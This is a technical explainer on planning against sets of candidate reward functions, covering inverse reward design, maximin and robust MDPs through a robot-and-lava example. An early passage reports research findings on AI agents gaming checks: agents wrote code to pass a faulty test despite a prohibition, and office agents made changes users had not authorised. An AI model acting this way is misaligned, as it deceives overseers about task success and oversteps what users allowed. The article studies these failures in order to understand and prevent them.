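# Risk-averse planning against a set of candidate reward functions

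## Why an agent should not take its stated reward literally

Risk-averse planning against a set of candidate reward functions is a method for choosing actions when an agent has a written objective but cannot be sure that it captures what the designer wanted. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can get into, and the usual kind of agent acts to collect the largest total. This can go wrong when the agent meets a situation that the designer did not consider when choosing the numbers. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she rewards getting to the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. She does not think of lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it, and a robot that maximises the reward as written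 drives into the lava because the shortest way to the target crosses it.

As a remedy, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants. Alice had lava-free places in mind when she wrote it, and in such places a reward that penalises lava heavily produces exactly the same driving as one that ignores lava. Her reward is therefore good evidence about what she wants on dirt and grass, but almost no evidence about what she wants on lava. The robot should keep every reward function that fits what Alice wrote and look for a plan that does tolerably well under all of them.

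### The basic terms

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent acting over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a single run.

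The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use it to write the expected score of a policy π under a reward R as a weighted sum:

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) is the occupancy of state s and action a under π, scaled so that all the occupancies add up to 1. The occupancy depends on the policy and the environment, but not on the reward.

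Features are measured properties of a state or trajectory, such as the number of steps on dirt. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, so changing the weights changes what the agent pursues. The proxy reward is the function the designer wrote down. The true reward is the function that would express what she wants, and the agent cannot observe it. A candidate reward is any function that might be the true reward, given what she specified, and the candidate set contains all the candidate rewards the agent considers when it plans.

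A side effect is harm that the proxy does not penalise because the designer did not think of it, as with the lava. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does badly on the true reward. A common example is a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect it again. Liu and colleagues use a sharper test, which counts a policy optimised for the proxy as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than some known reference policy. Alice's robot may well meet that test too, and the two labels overlap in practice.

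Both failures occur in current software agents. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven language models of the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. An automatic check compared every change an agent made with the changes the user had authorised. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made an unauthorised change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%. That figure is inflated by ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first and there was no goal to miss. On unambiguous tasks, the share among such runs was 4.1%.

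*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports an experiment with programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did it anyway. In teams, 33% did so in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to look at. A further experiment traced the gap to one sentence that appeared only in the teams' instructions, which said that code is accepted if it passes the tests the agent can see. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. These agents seem to have taken a proxy for success, passing the visible tests, literally despite an explicit prohibition.

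Some accidents have nothing to do with the reward, though. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran language models through a set of small grid environments, including one in which the layout of a lava field changes. GPT-5-mini recognised the lava tiles but walked into one because it misjudged where the safe gap was, a mistake that doubt about what the designer wanted would not have prevented.

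### Three routes and an unknown weight

In a simplified version of Alice's problem, reaching the target adds 10 to the robot's score and each step on dirt subtracts 1. The short route takes three steps on dirt and one on lava, while the long route goes around the lava and takes eight steps on dirt. Staying put scores 0.

Only the weight on lava is uncertain. Suppose it may be −20, 0 or +20. We include +20, which would look absurd to anyone who knows what lava is, because lava is unfamiliar to the robot and unfamiliar things are sometimes good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. The short route scores 10 − 3 plus the lava weight, and the long route scores 10 − 8 whatever the weight is.

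| Plan | Lava weight −20 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −13 | 7 | 27 |
| Long route | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward with no term for lava amounts to a reward with lava weight 0, so the literal agent works from the middle column alone. There 7 beats 2, and it takes the short route. If the true weight is −20, the agent ends up at −13 when it could have had 2 for certain. (A real robot may not even get a zero. In Alice's case a terrain classifier trained on dirt and grass has to label the lava as something, and the reward that comes out is arbitrary.)

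### Why averaging does not help

An obvious fix is for the agent to maximize its average reward over the three possible weights. If each weight has probability one third, the short route averages (−13 + 7 + 27) / 3 = 7, the long route 2, and staying put 0. These are the same scores the literal agent had, so the averaging agent also crosses the lava.

The reason lies in the formula for J. Because a policy's occupancy is the same under every reward, the score is linear in the reward, and the averaging can move inside the sum. With probabilities pᵢ on candidates Rᵢ:

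Σᵢ pᵢ J(π, Rᵢ) = Σ μ(s, a) [Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s, a)] = J(π, R̄)

where R̄ is the mean reward. Planning on average over the candidates is the same problem as planning for one reward, their mean, and here the mean lava weight is 0. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove the result for random reward functions in general, adapting an older proof for small finite problems. The main thing they need is that returns are bounded, which lets them swap the order of two averages, one over rewards and one over trajectories.

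Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the same objection to their own method, that an agent discards the uncertainty if it infers a distribution over rewards and then plans in expectation. If the three weights were −2,000, 0 and +2,000, the short route would still average 7, but its worst score would be −1,993.

Averaging is not always reckless. The averaging agent takes the short route only while the mean lava weight is above −5. If the +20 candidate is removed and the other two are equally likely, the mean falls to −10 and the agent goes around the lava. Its choice depends on the mean of the candidates, not their spread. Someone who trusts the probabilities may find this acceptable, since by definition no other rule gives a higher average reward. But Alice's training grounds had no lava, so her reward cannot change the relative probabilities of the lava weights, and the choice depends on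 the probabilities the robot started with.

The equivalence also assumes that the agent never learns more about the true reward. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats the case of an agent that will learn the true reward later. Until then, the agent does best by balancing the mean reward against its ability to do well under whichever reward turns out to be right. A robot that expects to hear from Alice tomorrow therefore has a reason to stay off the lava tonight if driving in would leave it unable to do anything else. That reason fades as the expected wait grows without limit, and maximising the mean is again optimal.

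### Doubt about the reward, bad luck, and a taste for safe bets

Once the lava weight is fixed, every route in the table has a single certain score, so the spread along the top row comes entirely from ignorance about the reward. If a robot instead knew its reward, but the short route scored −13, 7 or 27 at random with equal probability, the luck would average out and its total over a thousand trips would be near 7,000. Ignorance about the weight does not average out, because the weight is the same on every trip, so the total after a thousand trips is −13,000, 7,000 or 27,000.

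In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) use the standard terms "epistemic uncertainty" for not knowing which reward is right and "aleatoric risk" for chance in what happens next. They observe that most work on cautious reinforcement learning assumes the reward is known and guards against other risks. They also observe that methods that infer a distribution over rewards usually plan for its mean or its most probable candidate.

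In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) use notation that separates chance from uncertainty about the model. They first take an expectation over chance events within each possible model of the world, then apply a risk measure, a rule for reducing a spread of values to one number, across the models. Their models differ in transition probabilities and share a known reward, but the same two steps work if candidate rewards replace the transition models. Using the mean as the risk measure then gives the averaging agent above, while using the lowest value gives an agent that plans for the worst candidate.

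An agent that guards against bad luck can still fail if it doesn't doubt its model. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a driving task in which a short route through three hazard cells beats a safe detour on average but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. One agent estimated the crash probability from recorded data and then minimised its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst given fraction of cases. As long as the data contained no crashes, it estimated the probability as zero, so it found no bad cases to guard against and drove into the hazard. Another agent used the same kind of rule but considered the whole range of crash probabilities that were plausible given the data, and it never crashed. These agents did not know the odds, whereas Alice's robot does not know the reward, but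 a robot that is sure lava has weight 0 is in much the same position as the first agent, however cautious it is about bad luck.

"Risk-averse" also commonly describes an attitude to gambles over money or resources. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the research organisation Forethought proposes training AI systems to prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. The preference comes from diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less to the system than the one before. Under one of the utility functions the paper considers, 1 − e^(−0.01w) for wealth w in dollars, the certain $40 has a utility of about 0.33 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.32. Forethought hopes that a system with bad goals would then choose a small, dependable wage over a rebellion that might fail. Such a system can be completely certain of its goals. In the robot's place, with a lava weight of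 0, it would take the short route because it would see no risk in doing so.

### The candidates as a committee

A risk-averse agent rejects a plan if any candidate reward function scores it below staying put. In the table, the short route scores 27 under the candidate that values lava at +20 and −13 under the one that values it at −20. For an agent that averages the scores, the 27 more than makes up for the −13. The risk-averse agent rejects the short route because it is 13 points worse than staying put under the −20 candidate, and a high score under another candidate can't offset that. It accepts the long route, which scores 2 under every candidate. Maximin, the rule that picks the plan whose worst score is highest, also chooses the long route.

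Whether a candidate reward function counts against a plan depends on the planning rule and on the reference point, the behaviour that gets the same score under every candidate. If the reference point is staying put, the +20 candidate doesn't count against the long route, because the route scores 2 points more than staying put. But the route scores 25 points less than the best plan under that candidate, and minimax regret counts this kind of shortfall.

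## Inferring a set of candidate rewards from the designer's reward

The example of Alice's robot assumed three possible lava weights. A real agent needs a way to generate candidates that fit the reward its designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this problem inverse reward design. In ordinary reward design, a person who knows what she wants looks for a proxy reward that will make the robot behave well in the training environment she has in mind. In inverse reward design, the robot uses the proxy and the training environment to infer what she may have wanted.

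The method assumes that the designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment, and it assumes nothing about other environments. The numbers Alice wrote therefore matter only through the behaviour they cause in training. If two proxies would make the robot drive the same way on dirt and grass, the robot learns the same thing from either.

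Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, the robot has to weigh Alice's proxy against the others she could have written.

### The probability model

With linear rewards, a candidate is a list of weights w, and its score for a trajectory with features φ is the weighted sum w·φ. Let w̃ be the proxy's weights, and let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's trajectories when it follows the proxy in the training environment. Then w·φ̃ is how well the proxy works in training if w is the true reward. The probability that a designer with true reward w writes the proxy w̃ is

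P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and when β is large she almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every proxy she could have written, where φ is the vector of average features that each proxy would produce.

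Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability that the robot gave to w before it saw the proxy, and the result is the posterior.

Most uses of Bayes' rule involve a constant that is the same for every hypothesis, so it can be ignored. Z(w) differs between candidates, so the robot has to compute it. This is hard because each term requires the robot to solve a planning problem to work out how it would behave under a different proxy. Even with only three weights and 100 possible values for each, the robot would have to find a million plans.

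### What Alice's proxy reveals about grass and lava

Suppose Alice's training ground has a lawn between the start and the target, and the robot can either cross the grass or go round it. Going round scores 2 points higher than crossing under candidate A, and 2 points lower under candidate B. The two candidates start out equally probable. Half of the proxies Alice could have written would send the robot across the grass, and the other half would send it round. The proxy she actually wrote sends it round.

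If A is the true reward, the probability that Alice writes a proxy with this effect is e^(2β) / (e^(2β) + 1). If B is the true reward, it is 1 / (1 + e^(2β)). The odds in favour of A are therefore e^(2β), which is about 7.4 at β = 1 and about 403 at β = 3. The same proxy is much stronger evidence for A when the robot's model uses a higher β, which means it assumes Alice is more skilled.

To see what Z(w) does, suppose B also awards 10 points for reaching the target by either route. Going round now scores 10 under B and 2 under A. Without the normalising constant, the robot would favour B by e^8 to 1 at β = 1. But crossing the grass scores 12 under B, so a designer who wanted B would probably have written a proxy that makes the robot cross. Dividing by Z(w) accounts for this and returns the odds to 7.4 to 1 in favour of A.

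The odds also depend on which proxies count as possible. If nine in ten of them would have made the robot go around the grass anyway, Alice's choice is weaker evidence, and the odds for A at β = 1 fall to about 1.8.

No route on the training ground touches lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by 0 in exp(β w·φ̃) and in every term of Z(w). The lava weights −20, 0 and +20 therefore keep their prior probabilities for any value of β, unless the prior links lava to another feature, for instance by assuming that people who dislike grass tend to dislike lava too.

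The training ground contained no lava, so the robot's behavior there gives no evidence about lava's reward. If there had been lava and Alice's proxy had led the robot around it, the robot could have reasoned about lava as it did about the grass.

A related gap appears when two features always occur together in training. If two sensors for detecting the target always agree, only the sum of their weights affects any training score. Weights of 10 and 0 then fit Alice's proxy exactly as well as weights of 0 and 10, so the proxy doesn't determine which sensor the robot should rely on if they later disagree.

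### Two approximations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w) in two ways. One is to sample a manageable number of proxies, find the robot's behaviour under each, and add up the results. They found that it helps to include one extra term, for the behaviour that is best under the candidate itself:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the features produced by the i-th sampled proxy, and φ_w is those produced by planning for w. The 2017 paper prints the first term as w·φ_w, without the exponential or β, which is almost certainly a misprint. If w·φ_w is 10 and β is 1, the printed term is 10, while the exponential is about 22,000. If w·φ_w is negative enough, the normalising constant becomes negative, which makes no sense for a sum of probabilities. Hadfield-Menell gives the formula with the exponential in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial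 Intelligence* (2021). He suggests that the extra term helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials is often close to the whole sum, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the one that is optimal for w.

Suppose that, in the lawn example, the robot samples four proxies and all four produce plans that go round the grass. Without the extra term, A and B come out equally likely, because the sample contains nothing for Alice to have rejected. With the term, the constant for B includes the crossing that B prefers, and the odds for A at β = 1 are about 2.3, which is well below 7.4 but still favours the right candidate. The robot can reuse the sampled plans for every candidate, so it needs to compute only one more plan for each new one.

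The other approximation borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour. In the maximum-entropy version, the demonstrator produces a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w·φ(ξ)), so better trajectories are more likely but none is impossible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the total over proxies with a total over trajectories, raised to the power β:

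P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) [exp(w·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β

The expression in square brackets is the probability of one demonstration with features φ̃, so raising it to the power β gives the probability of β such demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave under Alice's proxy in the training environment, treats this behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and infers the reward from them. The better it believes Alice is at designing rewards, the larger the β it uses. This way, it no longer has to compute a plan for every possible proxy.

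On the lawn, the approximation gives the same odds of A over B as the original model, but different odds of A over a candidate C that gives both routes the same reward. In the original model, a designer who wanted C would still, half the time, write a proxy that makes the robot go round, so the odds of A over C can't exceed 2, however large β is. With three pretended demonstrations the odds are about 5.5, and with ten they are nearly 290. The approximation can therefore nearly eliminate candidates that the original model would keep. This matters to a cautious robot because a candidate that gives grass no weight may heavily penalize something else.

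### From a distribution to a set

A robot that plans for the worst case needs a set of candidate rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a finite sample of weights from the posterior, which may miss unlikely candidates. At β = 1, candidate B has a posterior probability of about 12% and is almost certain to appear in a sample of 100. At β = 3, its probability is about 0.25% and 78% of such samples don't contain it, so the robot would usually accept a plan that is terrible under B. The choice of β therefore affects which candidates can block a plan, as well as how likely the robot considers them.

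### Several proxies for several environments

Designers often find that a change to the reward fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, propose that the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and leave it to the robot to combine them. They call this independent reward design. If the designer's errors in different environments are independent, given the true reward, the probabilities multiply:

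P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Here Mᵢ is the environment for which Alice wrote proxy w̃ᵢ. If she writes a proxy for a second lawn with the same trade-off and the robot goes round there too, the odds of A over B at β = 1 rise from 7.4 to about 55.

A proxy reward for a different lawn can narrow the candidate rewards more than another proxy for a similar lawn. Suppose each extra step on dirt carries a penalty of 1 point. If Alice's proxy sends the robot round one lawn, taking 3 extra steps, the penalty for crossing that grass is probably more than 3 points. If her proxy for another lawn of the same size sends the robot across because going round would take 8 extra steps, the penalty for crossing is probably less than 8. Together the two proxies put the penalty between 3 and 8, and further lawns with a detour of 3 steps would not narrow that range. *Multi-Modal,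 Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by measuring what fraction of all possible weights remains feasible after feedback in various layouts. How precisely the weights can be inferred depends on how the features of the available routes differ within each layout, not on the amount of feedback.

Ratner and colleagues tested their method with 30 people who designed rewards for a grid world and 60 who designed rewards for a simulated robot arm near a person and a vase. Participants set the reward weights with sliders. Writing a separate proxy for each environment took on average 51.4% less time than writing one proxy for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible true reward. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain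 types. The two methods performed about the same when each environment contained only two types or all five.

In another study, Ratner and colleagues varied the size of the feasible reward set, their term for the rewards that produce the desired trajectory in an environment. When this set was small, participants took longer to find a reward that worked, but the robot then did better in new environments. This suggests that a proxy that is harder to get right gives more information about what the designer wants.

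These results provide little evidence about unforeseen harm. The experimenters showed participants the trajectory they should aim for, so participants didn't have to think of what might be missing, and the robot planned for the mean of the posterior instead of its worst member. The method also can't make up for something that is missing from every environment. If Alice writes proxies for a hundred environments without lava, the lava weight drops out of all hundred factors.

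### Candidates without probabilities

A robot can also build its candidate set without a prior or a value for β. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. If a person prefers one trajectory to another, the true reward must score the preferred one at least as high. If an expert's behaviour is at most t points short of optimal, the true reward must satisfy

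J(π_E, R) ≥ max over π of J(π, R) − t

where π_E is the expert's policy. The feasible set contains all the rewards that satisfy every constraint, so it is the intersection of the sets that the separate pieces of feedback allow.

This scheme applies to Alice's proxy if the robot treats the proxy's training behaviour as the expert's. Under candidate B, going round the grass scores 2 points less than crossing it, so the robot excludes B if t = 0 and keeps it if t = 2. The tolerance t plays a similar part to β, but each candidate is now either in the set or out of it, so mistakes do more harm. If A is the true reward and Alice mistakenly writes a proxy that sends the robot across the grass, a robot with t = 0 permanently excludes A. In the probability model, A would keep a probability of about 12% at β = 1.

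All three lava weights satisfy the constraint, whatever t is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when several rewards are consistent with the same behaviour. They expect that this ambiguity cannot be removed in general, since people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. According to Lazzati and Metelli, the usual response is to collect more feedback or make stronger assumptions until little besides the true reward is left. They propose keeping the whole set and measuring how large a loss the remaining ambiguity could cause.

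Their measure depends on what the reward is for. Let L(R, x) be the loss from choosing x if R is the true reward. The uninformativeness of the feedback for that use is

min over x of max over R in the feasible set of L(R, x)

or the worst-case loss that remains after the best possible choice. For planning in a new environment, the loss is the shortfall from the best policy, so this is the quantity that minimax regret minimises. Suppose the only remaining doubt is whether lava is worth −20, 0 or +20. On a new lawn without lava, the candidates agree about every route, and the uninformativeness is 0. On the map with the three plans considered earlier, it is 15 if the robot has to commit to one of them. The short route can fall 15 points short of the best plan, the long route 25, and staying put 27. (The smallest of these belongs to the route through the lava, because the +20 candidate makes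 avoiding it look so expensive.) If the figure is too high for the task, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or, if there is none to be had, accepting a weaker guarantee.

In the paper's example, the robot has to predict how much a person prefers one way of driving down a three-lane road over another. The true difference in score is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrow the possible difference to between −0.62 and 1.02, so the robot still can't tell which way the person prefers. The safest prediction is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

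Worst-case figures of this kind need limits on the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes problems in which every policy has an infinite worst-case loss if the feasible set is unbounded. For example, if the weight on lava could be any number, crossing it could be arbitrarily bad, and so could avoiding it. Lazzati and Metelli keep every reward between 0 and 1. The choice of limits matters most for features without feedback, since nothing else restricts their weights.

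### When the true reward is missing from the set

None of this protects Alice if the candidate set contains no reward close to what she wants, which can happen when the robot has the wrong features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain coded as RGB values (the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour). They doubt that any linear reward on these values would represent the true reward well.

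The colours in their illustrations, yellow for the target, green for grass and red for lava, show how badly this can fail. On a screen, pure yellow is red plus green, so a linear reward with no constant term must value the target at the sum of the values of lava and grass. If the target is worth 10 and grass −1, lava has to be worth 11. Every candidate that rewards the target and penalises grass will also reward lava, so planning for the worst of them won't keep the robot out of lava. The robot also has no reason to treat lava as unfamiliar, because red was already present in the target's yellow.

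More information from the person may not close a gap like this. Hadfield-Menell studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders, and shows that the robot can keep making suboptimal choices indefinitely if its model leaves out properties she cares about.

The prior can also exclude the true reward. A candidate with a prior probability of 0 keeps a posterior probability of 0, whatever Alice writes. The prior alone determines which lava weights the robot considers. Suppose the true lava weight is −20 but the prior allows only weights between −4 and +4. The short route then scores at least 3 under every candidate and the long route scores 2, so even a robot that plans for the worst case drives through the lava. Risk-averse planning changes the route only if the prior allows weights below −5. A reviewer asked Hadfield-Menell and colleagues what should be done about the prior,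 but accepted that there would be no universal answer.

The robot also needs a correct model of how Alice makes mistakes. Inverse reward design assumes that her errors are random and that those that lose more true reward are rarer, but real designers may be biased in one direction. If Alice is always too lenient about grass, her proxies for five lawns may all send the robot across when it should go round. The robot will multiply the five probabilities as if her errors were independent, and at β = 1 it will favour the wrong candidate by e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1.

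The robot also has to assume the right environment for Alice's design. If it wrongly believes that she tested her proxy on the map with the three routes, where the proxy leads to the short route through the lava, it would conclude that she is happy with that route. If half the possible proxies led to the short route and half to the long one, the robot would favour a lava weight of 0 over −20 by about three million to one at β = 1. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, which found that a wrong assumption about the options a person was choosing from can be catastrophic in some cases.

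Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely correct, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models to smaller ones. Learning the model of the person from the same data as the reward does not easily avoid this difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that prefers simple explanations will always find some degenerate solutions when it tries to infer both.

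A low β offers some crude protection. At β = 0.1, Alice's five biased proxies favour the wrong candidate by only 2.7 to 1, and the right one will almost certainly appear in a sample of any reasonable size. But a low β also weakens sound evidence about grass by the same amount, and the set will include more candidates that assign low reward to good plans.

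## Planning for the worst candidate

Once the robot has a candidate set, it can use maximin to choose the plan whose lowest score across the candidates is highest:

max over π of min over i of J(π, Rᵢ)

In the example with three routes, the lowest scores are −13 for the short route, 2 for the long route and 0 for staying put. The robot therefore takes the long route, which scores at least 2 points as long as one of the candidates is right.

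Maximin uses no probabilities, so an unlikely lava weight in the set counts as much as a likely one. If the lowest weight is −2,000 instead of −20, the robot still takes the long route.

### Origins in statistics and economics

The rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) considered a statistician who has to make a decision from data without knowing which probability distribution produced them. Each decision has a known loss under each possible distribution, and a minimax solution makes the largest expected loss as small as possible. If a score is a loss with its sign reversed, this is the same as making the lowest expected score as high as possible. Wald treated the problem as a game between the statistician and an imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution. He then used results about two-person games in which one player's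 gain is the other's loss to prove that minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions.

Economists came to a similar rule from the way people bet. Suppose one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn can explain this, because if they don't care about the colour, the probability must be one half, which would make the two urns equally good.

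Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that people consider a set of probabilities and value each bet at its lowest expected utility. If the unknown urn could hold any mix, a $100 bet on either black or red is worth nothing in its worst case. The same bet on the known urn is worth $50 (taking utility to be money). Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when they have this form. Under one of the less familiar axioms, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on wins half the time, whatever the unknown urn's mix.

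Both theories take the value of each outcome as known and the probabilities as uncertain. Alice's robot may know where each route leads and be unsure only how much that outcome is worth. Its problem still fits the older framework if the unknown state of the world is which candidate is the true reward, and the set contains every probability distribution over the candidates. The lowest average score across those distributions then equals the lowest score under any single candidate. But this assumes that a point under one candidate is worth the same as a point under another. Gilboa and Schmeidler don't need that assumption because they have only one utility function.

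### A linear program

A robot can find the maximin plan much faster by searching over occupancies instead of policies, because the score under any candidate is a weighted sum of occupancies. It can't try every policy, since even a grid with 100 cells and four moves in each has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies.

Not every set of numbers is a possible occupancy, since the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. This gives one equation for each state s′:

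Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads there. The last sum runs over all states and actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, shows that any non-negative numbers satisfying these flow equations are the occupancy of some policy. With K candidates, the maximin problem becomes:

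maximise t, subject to

- t ≤ Σ μ(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) for each candidate i = 1, …, K
- the flow equation for each state s′
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action

The guaranteed score is t. It can't exceed the plan's score under any candidate, so maximizing t maximizes the plan's lowest score. The objective and constraints are linear in t and μ, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. The grid with 1,000 candidates gives 401 unknowns, 100 flow equations and 1,000 candidate constraints. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) credits McMahan, Gordon and Blum with the linear programming approach to maximin.

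To turn the solution back into a policy, the robot divides the occupancy of each action by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b)

In states that it never visits, it can do anything.

Let x, y and z be the probabilities of taking the short route, taking the long route and staying put. The three candidate reward functions give the constraints t ≤ −13x + 2y, t ≤ 7x + 2y and t ≤ 27x + 2y. Any chance of taking the short route lowers the first bound on t, so the best choice is to always take the long route (y = 1), which gives t = 2.

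The candidate set can also be infinite. If each of ten weights can lie anywhere between two limits, a plan's lowest score always occurs at one of the 1,024 combinations of extreme weights. Grand-Clément notes that an equivalent linear program describes the whole set, so the robot doesn't have to list these combinations.

Another possibility is a set that contains every reward within a distance α of the proxy. For this case, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, derive the worst-case score directly:

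J(π, R̃) − α‖μ‖

With Euclidean distance, ‖μ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared occupancies. An agent that spends all its time on one state-action pair loses α, while one that divides its time equally among four pairs loses only α/2. Compared with the proxy R̃, the worst reward in the set takes the most away from whatever the agent does most often, so the agent has a reason to spread its visits.

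### The least favourable reward

Grand-Clément proves that the agent can reach the best guarantee with a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state. Remembering earlier states and actions doesn't help, because for any policy with memory, some stationary policy has the same occupancy. The result holds for any closed and bounded set of rewards, including any finite set.

If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference:

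max over π of min over R of J(π, R) = min over R of max over π of J(π, R)

On the left side of the equation, the agent commits to a policy and is then scored under the reward that is worst for that policy, while on the right it learns the reward before choosing. Because the two sides are equal, the set contains at least one reward under which no policy beats the maximin score, even though learning the reward first would normally be an advantage. In the example with three routes, the −20 candidate is such a reward. No plan scores more than 2 under it, so no plan can guarantee more than 2.

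A finite set of candidates isn't convex, but adding all weighted averages of its members makes it convex without changing any plan's worst-case score. This is because a plan's score under an average of candidates is never below its lowest score under the candidates being averaged.

This equality, called duality, also connects maximin with the averaging agent that drove through the lava. The maximin plan is always one of the best plans for some probability-weighted average of the candidates. In this example, any probabilities that put the mean lava weight at −5 or below work. But the right probabilities depend on the map, so no single pessimistic prior makes an averaging agent match a maximin agent on every map.

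### When the best plan is a coin toss

Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions. Under one candidate, the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0. Under the other candidate, the rewards are swapped. An agent that always takes the same action earns 0 under one of the candidates. If it instead chooses between the actions with equal probability, it earns an average of one half per step under both, which is the highest average any policy can guarantee.

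This kind of hedging can be dangerous when the agent acts only once. Suppose Alice's robot has two shortcuts across unfamiliar terrain. One scores −8 under the first candidate and +12 under the second, and the other scores +12 under the first and −8 under the second. Staying put scores 0 under both. Each shortcut's worst score is −8, so a robot that must pick a single plan stays put. But a coin toss between the shortcuts averages 2 under both candidates, so the linear program returns the coin toss. The robot then has an even chance of losing 8 points, whichever candidate is right.

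The linear program protects against uncertainty about the reward, but it averages over the outcomes of the coin toss. If a single bad run would be a disaster, the designer can forbid randomisation or add a penalty for unlucky outcomes, for instance with conditional value at risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define their worst-case plan as a single trajectory, which excludes the coin toss. If randomisation is forbidden, the planner has to make yes-or-no choices between actions, and the linear program alone no longer solves the problem.

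### Why uncertain transitions are harder

Most work on robust Markov decision processes assumes that the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, which is a much harder problem than not knowing the rewards. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and after each choice it returns to the start and chooses again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy tosses a coin every time and guarantees a discounted total of about 2.4. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see where it ends up, and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees about 4.3.

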